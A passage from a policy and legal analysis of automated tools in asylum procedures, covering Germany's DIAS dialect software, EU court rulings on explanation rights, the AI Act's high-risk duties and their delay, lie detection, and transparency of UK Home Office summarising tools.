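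The Court also doubted that F had consented freely, because the authority could have held a refusal against him. It prohibited such tests for sexual orientation because they intruded on a very intimate part of a person's identity and a competent interviewer could assess the applicant's statements without them. Even if the tests had some reliability, they gave only an indication, which the Court considered of limited interest, particularly when the applicant's statements were not contradictory.

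The prohibition does not extend to DIAS. Describing a picture is far less intimate than a test of sexual orientation, and the Court pointed out that such tests are more intrusive than psychological reports with other purposes. The requirement of reliability is easier to apply to DIAS, since it would be strange to hold a result produced without an expert to a lower standard than a psychologist's report. A judge who applied this standard would have to ask for DIAS's error rates on recordings of real applicants, which BAMF has not published.

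*F* also weakens the German government's usual defence that a DIAS result is only an indication. If the result is only an indication, it deserves little weight against an applicant whose account is otherwise consistent. The court was interpreting a directive that the EU has since replaced, but it also relied on Charter rights that still apply.

### The right to an explanation

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people may learn about an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet gave her an answer that could hardly explain the refusal. It sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain data about her equal weight.

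The Court reasoned that people can't effectively use their right under the General Data Protection Regulation to contest a solely automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The agency therefore had to explain, in plain and concise language, the procedure and principles it had actually applied. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because few people could understand them. The Court suggested that the agency might tell the woman how much different data about her would have changed the result.

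Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. The German government likewise keeps the calculation behind BAMF's name program secret as the supplier's intellectual property. Where the judgment applies, a judge would at least have to look at that calculation.

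However, the judgment probably doesn't apply to a routine DIAS report, because the right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Even after the SCHUFA judgment, DIAS most likely falls outside that category. The ordinary right of access is broader and covers personal data whether or not a decision was automated, including data the organisation generated itself. Hamid could use this right to request the result "80 percent Farsi" and, if BAMF still has it, the recording a linguist would need.

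Even a full explanation might not help Hamid much. A credit customer can understand that a higher income would have improved the score, but the hundreds of numbers that represent a voice mean nothing to the speaker. Hamid would benefit more from knowing that DIAS has only two labels for Persian and how often it assigns "Farsi" to Afghans who grew up in Iran. The Court did not mention error rates among the things an explanation must contain.

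### Why no case on DIAS was pending

Beck reports that no court case on DIAS was pending in June 2026. There were many possible plaintiffs, since DIAS reports have failed to support the claims of thousands of applicants.

Several explanations are harmless. Interviewers may usually accept what applicants say about a contradiction, so that the report has no further effect. People who made false claims have little reason to draw attention to the report. And German courts examine whether a person needs protection, so a judge can correct a mistake about origin in an ordinary appeal without ruling on the software. A case that involves a DIAS report may therefore not count as a case "on DIAS".

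Other explanations are more worrying. Applicants and their lawyers may not notice that a report influenced a refusal. Lawyers also have little time and no error rates for particular groups to cite, and most applicants can't afford an independent linguist. A lawyer with a good witness or a birth certificate will also sensibly use that before disputing statistics.

Organised support seems to matter too. A civil rights organisation backed the successful challenge to Germany's phone searches, and a team of linguists backed the British appeals against language analyses done by people. The phone searches were also easier to challenge than DIAS, because copying someone's phone is a serious intrusion even if the data never affect the decision.

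The lack of cases is therefore poor evidence that DIAS works well, but it doesn't prove that the software has caused many wrongful refusals. BAMF could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how often applicants win in court after a report contradicts them, compared with applicants of the same nationality whose reports support them.

### What a wrong record costs under the new EU rules

The EU asylum rules that have applied since June 2026 leave less time to correct a mistake. Manzotti described the procedure in advance. Authorities must screen people within seven days at the border or three days inside the country. They enter a nationality on a form and note whether the person declared it or the authorities confirmed it. If an applicant says an entry is wrong, officials must record the objection. But the objection does not affect the screening, and the regulation provides no way to challenge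 the entry at that stage.

The recorded nationality can then determine the procedure. Suppose a Syrian has worked in Cairo for years and officials record him as Egyptian. If the protection rate for Egyptians is low enough, he will get an accelerated procedure and possibly a border procedure, which makes it harder to reach lawyers and collect evidence. The authorities can also use the border procedure for people they think have concealed their nationality, so insisting that he is Syrian could count against him.

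If the state rejects his claim, his appeal may not automatically suspend his removal. He would then have to persuade a court to let him stay while it examines the case. He might have to do this before a relative has sent an extract from the Syrian civil register or a linguist has heard his recording. If the state removes him before the court decides, winning the appeal may come too late to help him. Manzotti adds that changing a recorded nationality during the asylum procedure can be extremely complicated.

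The screening form does not formally settle the matter, because the asylum authority still has to examine the claim. Quick decisions also benefit applicants with clear evidence, who would otherwise wait for months. No common European dialect tool yet exists that could produce such an entry. If the authorities introduce one at screening, they could limit the harm with a rule that its result alone may never justify the entry "confirmed by the authorities".

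## Testing, disclosure and legal control of the tools

An applicant who contests a result may get one mistake corrected, but seldom learns that the tool works poorly for a whole group. A Yemeni applicant could not have learned from a single report that results from DIAS, Germany's dialect software, no longer supported most Yemenis' claims. Someone has to examine the tool itself to discover this kind of failure, whether the authority, an outside evaluator, the public, or a regulator or court with the power to intervene.

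### What different checks can catch

Internal tests can usually draw on the best material, because an authority can use real recordings and transcripts that it could never give to outsiders. But the authority also decides what counts as an error. According to Illingworth, Home Office specialists failed 45 of the 203 interview summaries they checked. Under their marking rules, though, a summary can't fail solely because it scores poorly for leaving out important facts.

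Independent evaluators can examine how a tool was tested as well as its results. For DIAS, they could ask whether the test recordings resemble those of real applicants and how the software performs on each dialect. TH Nürnberg, a German technical university, carried out an external evaluation of DIAS in 2024. As of June 2026, its white paper had not appeared and had no publication date, according to Beck on Verfassungsblog. BAMF may have used the results to improve the software, but judges and lawyers have had no published findings from the evaluation to cite, and outsiders can't tell whether bad results or slow editing explains the delay.

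Public disclosure can reveal faults that nobody at the authority was looking for. The jump in contradictions for Yemenis became public because members of parliament asked for figures by nationality. But disclosing faults doesn't correct them, and the government was free to publish those figures without explaining them.

Regulators and courts can force an authority to change, but they are slow and can only enforce existing rules. The Afghan woman who sued BAMF in May 2020 over the search of her phone waited until February 2023 for the final judgment, and parliament changed the law a year later. Hardly any rules covered the tools' error rates. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is meant to fill that gap.

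### Duties under the AI Act

The Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk and permits them only under duties of testing, documentation and human oversight. Its Annex III lists these uses. Four entries concern migration, asylum and border control:

- polygraphs and similar tools;
- tools that assess the security, health or irregular-migration risk that a person poses;
- tools that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing the reliability of evidence;
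- tools that detect, recognise or identify people, except for checks of travel documents.

The main duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The provider must manage risks, use training and test data that suit the setting and the people concerned, and keep technical documentation. In the instructions for use, it must also state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups.

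An authority that uses the system must monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. Before first use, the authority must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them.

Under these duties, BAMF would have to train its interviewers in the limits of DIAS and could no longer reply that no error rate exists. If Hamid received a refusal based on a dialect report, he could ask what role the report had played. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, the AI Act's right to an explanation also applies when a person decides on the basis of a tool's output. BAMF could still dispute that it had based the refusal on the report.

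The Act has two major weaknesses. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so a provider could declare a recognition rate of 73 percent and argue that this is appropriate for a tool that only gives an indication. And for most asylum tools, the provider checks its own compliance. BAMF had DIAS built and runs it under its own name, so BAMF is probably both the provider and the user. Only systems that also fall under the Act's separate entry on biometrics, such as emotion recognition, may need a third-party assessment.

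Supervision is supposed to make up for this. Each country must assign it to its data protection authority or a similarly independent body, which can demand documents and order corrections. But each country decides to what extent regulators may fine public authorities, so BAMF may be less exposed to fines than a private company.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The legislators said that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. Starting without them would have made compliance harder, but asylum authorities could have begun to measure false alarms without waiting for a European standard.

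The Act will apply to systems already in use by December 2027 only once their design changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and authorities must bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030. DIAS could therefore run for 13 years before BAMF has to meet the high-risk duties.

This rule gives BAMF a reason not to improve the software. Replacing its ageing i-vector method would probably count as a significant change and trigger the duties at once. It is less clear whether retraining the software on new recordings would count. A transition period is reasonable for a harmless old system that would be expensive to document, but it is less reasonable for DIAS, because nobody outside BAMF can check its error rates.

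The tool that the Dutch immigration service, IND, is developing in its CELIA project will not be ready before 2028, so it would have to comply with the Act from its first day of use. In 2029, an applicant tested with this tool in the Netherlands could have the Act's protection, while an applicant tested with DIAS in Germany might still have to rely on data protection and asylum law.

### Which tools count as high-risk

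The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples for each entry. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The draft isn't binding, but supervisory authorities are likely to follow the final text.

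A provider may exempt a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares an assessment without materially influencing it. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects of them by automated means, can never be exempted. The provider must document its reasons for an exemption and register the system, and a supervisory authority can overrule the provider's decision.

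| Tool | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Dialect recognition that indicates an origin | High-risk |
| Lie detection | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Phone analysis that tests an applicant's route or contacts | High-risk |
| Phone analysis that lists all location data neutrally | Possibly exempt |
| Comparison that flags discrepancies relevant to credibility | High-risk |
| Comparison that marks word-for-word differences | Exempt |
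| Transcription, translation and neutral summaries | Exempt |

Most importantly, under the draft, human involvement does not change what a system is intended for. A provider can't escape the duties by promising that an official will make the final decision, or by splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts that together influence decisions.

The IND had reached a similar conclusion about its planned dialect tool. It considers the tool high-risk and finds that the exemptions do not apply, because officials would use the result as an indication or for preselection. The German government uses the same description, "only an indication", to play down the need for error rates. The IND's reading is more convincing, because a tool that selects whose origin officials will investigate further affects the examination even if officials never cite its result in a refusal.

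IND has also set itself conditions beyond classification. Before anyone uses an AI tool, it wants to establish whether the tool gives reliable results, and in which cases. Outside academics can review the methods through an expert group. If an authority wants to justify a refusal with language evidence, IND advises it to commission a full analysis by a human expert. These are good intentions, and their value will depend on whether IND publishes the results if the tool performs badly.

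### The gap for interview summaries

The exemption for neutral summaries would probably cover a program like the Home Office's if an EU country introduced one. The Commission reasons that a summary for the file doesn't assess the applicant. An official can still read the transcript, and applying the full high-risk duties to every transcription or translation program would heavily burden tools that often help applicants too.

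Under the draft, a system loses the exemption if it adds elements that were not in the applicant's statements. The summary of Hamid's interview did this when it changed unknown armed men into members of the Taliban. But the classification depends on what the provider intends, and no provider intends such errors. Only testing can show whether a summariser is neutral in practice, and the exemption removes the duty to test.

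It is also doubtful that a summary can be neutral in the sense the Commission needs. In another example, the Commission describes summaries that set no priorities, but nobody can reduce fifty pages to two without deciding what matters. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission classifies a system as high-risk if it uses the content of a live case to prioritise issues. A supervisory authority could rely on that passage to reject the exemption, but it would first have to learn that the summaries influence decisions.

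A better rule would make the exemption depend on evidence. The provider could compare a sample of summaries with the transcripts, count the statements that the software changed or dropped, and show that officials noticed these changes and omissions. That would be far less work than meeting the full set of high-risk duties.

Phone reports are another borderline case. Officials use them to test a claimed origin, although BAMF could argue that the tables of contacts and languages merely present data. The Commission lists a person's location and movements among the personal aspects that profiling evaluates. On that reading, an automated evaluation of where someone has been or belongs could never be exempt.

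BAMF's name program might fall outside the Act, which does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules written by people. The program converts names by fixed rules and looks up how common they are. A tool this simple could be exempt from the Act's duties even if it is unreliable.

### Why lie detection remains legal

The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble gives two grounds for the ban: the science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employees and pupils have little power to refuse. Both grounds apply at least as strongly to a traumatised asylum applicant whose claim depends on the official interviewing them.

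The limit resulted from a political compromise. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the ban to include law enforcement and border management, but the final text left them out. Nobody has shown that the systems tried at Europe's borders work. The state may have a stronger interest in detecting deception at a border than an employer has in reading moods, but that interest would justify an intrusive tool only if the tool worked.

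Under the draft guidelines, analysing the face, voice or gaze to infer deception is high-risk even if the officer receives only a "supplementary credibility indicator". The European Commission gives automation bias as one reason. Some uses could be banned outright. A system that ranked migrants' general trustworthiness over time might amount to social scoring, which the Act prohibits, and some attempts to predict crimes from a person's gaze or speech might fall under a separate ban.

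AI systems on the AI Act's high-risk list may be used only if their use is also lawful under other EU and national law. The iBorderCtrl consortium itself thought that lie detection at borders would need a new legal basis, which the AI Act does not provide.

There may be a loophole for tools whose providers state a purpose other than detecting deception. Such a tool is unlikely to count as a polygraph, even if it analyses the same signals. The developers of MMCAT, who now call it an interview support system, might argue this. However, if the software infers emotions from faces, it would be high-risk under the entry on biometrics.

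### A register that the public cannot read

The Act sets up a public EU database of high-risk systems, but systems for asylum, migration, border control and policing go into a restricted section that only the Commission and the competent national authorities can read. Even there, a provider doesn't have to describe the data the system uses or how it works, and an asylum authority doesn't have to enter a summary of its fundamental rights assessment.

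Regulators can still use the restricted register to find out that a tool exists. Under the 2026 amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the supervisory authority if they need it for their work. A German equality body could therefore request DIAS's results for Yemenis once the duties apply. Hamid's lawyer could not use the register for that purpose, and the Act would not have required anyone to publish the TH Nürnberg evaluation.

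Requests for information are not a reliable way to learn about these tools. In January 2026, Michelle Pfeifer (2026) asked the EUAA about its planned language platform through AsktheEU.org, a website for such requests. In April, the site listed the request as "long overdue". The Commission had replied in February to a request about CELIA.

### The British record

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Government policy requires departments to list the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making in a public register. In principle, a public register is better for applicants than the EU's restricted section. But Open Rights Group found that neither of the Home Office's two asylum tools was in the register in October 2026. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, counted 11 high-risk systems missing across government, including these two.

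The Home Office has also withheld its instructions to the summarising model and released its data protection assessments only with redactions. Its marking form and equality assessments were also unpublished, according to Illingworth. It had no plans for an independent audit. Unlike BAMF, which has not published the TH Nürnberg study, the Home Office did publish its evaluation of the 2024 pilots, but pilot results can't replace evidence from regular use.

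The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office, could examine the tools from inside the department. In October 2026, WIRED reported that the inspectorate was considering this and had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the next year. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's report, the inspectorate said it was aware of concerns about the tools but would not confirm any topic before publishing its annual priorities.

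Inspectors can interview staff and compare files, which could reveal things that documents alone cannot, such as how much of a transcript officials read after seeing the summary. But inspectors can only recommend changes, so the Home Office would remain free to continue as before.

Any evaluation may also become outdated quickly. WIRED reported that the tools were based on GPT-4, which OpenAI told WIRED it would retire in January 2027. Open Rights Group identified the model as the later GPT-4o. If the Home Office has to change models, it will need to repeat its tests, because a new model may omit different facts even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

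### The case for secrecy

Authorities keep details of these tools secret mainly because dishonest applicants could use them to beat a test, and criminals or hostile states could exploit them. These concerns are serious in some cases, but a test's error rate is different from information about how to pass it.

BAMF has good reason not to publish the picture that applicants describe for its dialect software, since people could rehearse the description. Publishing error rates would help an impostor less, because few people can keep up a dialect that isn't their own. A table of the dialects the software confuses might show an Iraqi that claiming to come from eastern Syria is safer than claiming to come from Damascus. But anyone who knows the region could already guess that, and a Syrian from the east may need the table to explain why the software wrongly flagged them.

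The obvious ways to cheat a phone check, such as deleting data or bringing another device, require no inside knowledge. BAMF also gets the unlocking codes from applicants, so publishing the language classifier's error rates would not reveal a secret method of breaking into phones.

Keeping a lie detector's signals secret is hard to justify. Publishing them does little harm if people can't control them. If people can, trained smugglers will eventually learn to do so despite the secrecy, and the software will mainly flag people who haven't practised. Neither possibility justifies hiding the error rates, which were among the issues in the lawsuit over iBorderCtrl's documents.

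Applicants have little opportunity to manipulate an interview summary. An applicant who knew the model's instructions might phrase an answer to make it more prominent in the summary, but the official would still have the transcript. Publishing the instructions, or at least giving them to an independent tester, would therefore carry very little risk.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for tools used to choose whom to investigate. If a fraud detector flags statements above a certain similarity score, a firm that sells false stories could rewrite them until they score below it. The ICO, the British information regulator, accepted a similar concern when it let the Home Office withhold parts of the rules for IPIC, a tool that prioritises immigration cases. Yet the United States lists its plagiarism detector for asylum applications in a public inventory. An authority can disclose that a tool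 exists and how often it errs without revealing the threshold.

In *New report*, a press release from October 2026, Open Rights Group accuses British officials of routinely invoking national security to refuse or redact information about AI in immigration. The group campaigns against these tools, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was justified. A regulator or judge could read the full document and decide, as the EU's Court of Justice required for trade secrets in credit scoring. BAMF could publish the TH Nürnberg evaluation without any passages that would help impostors.
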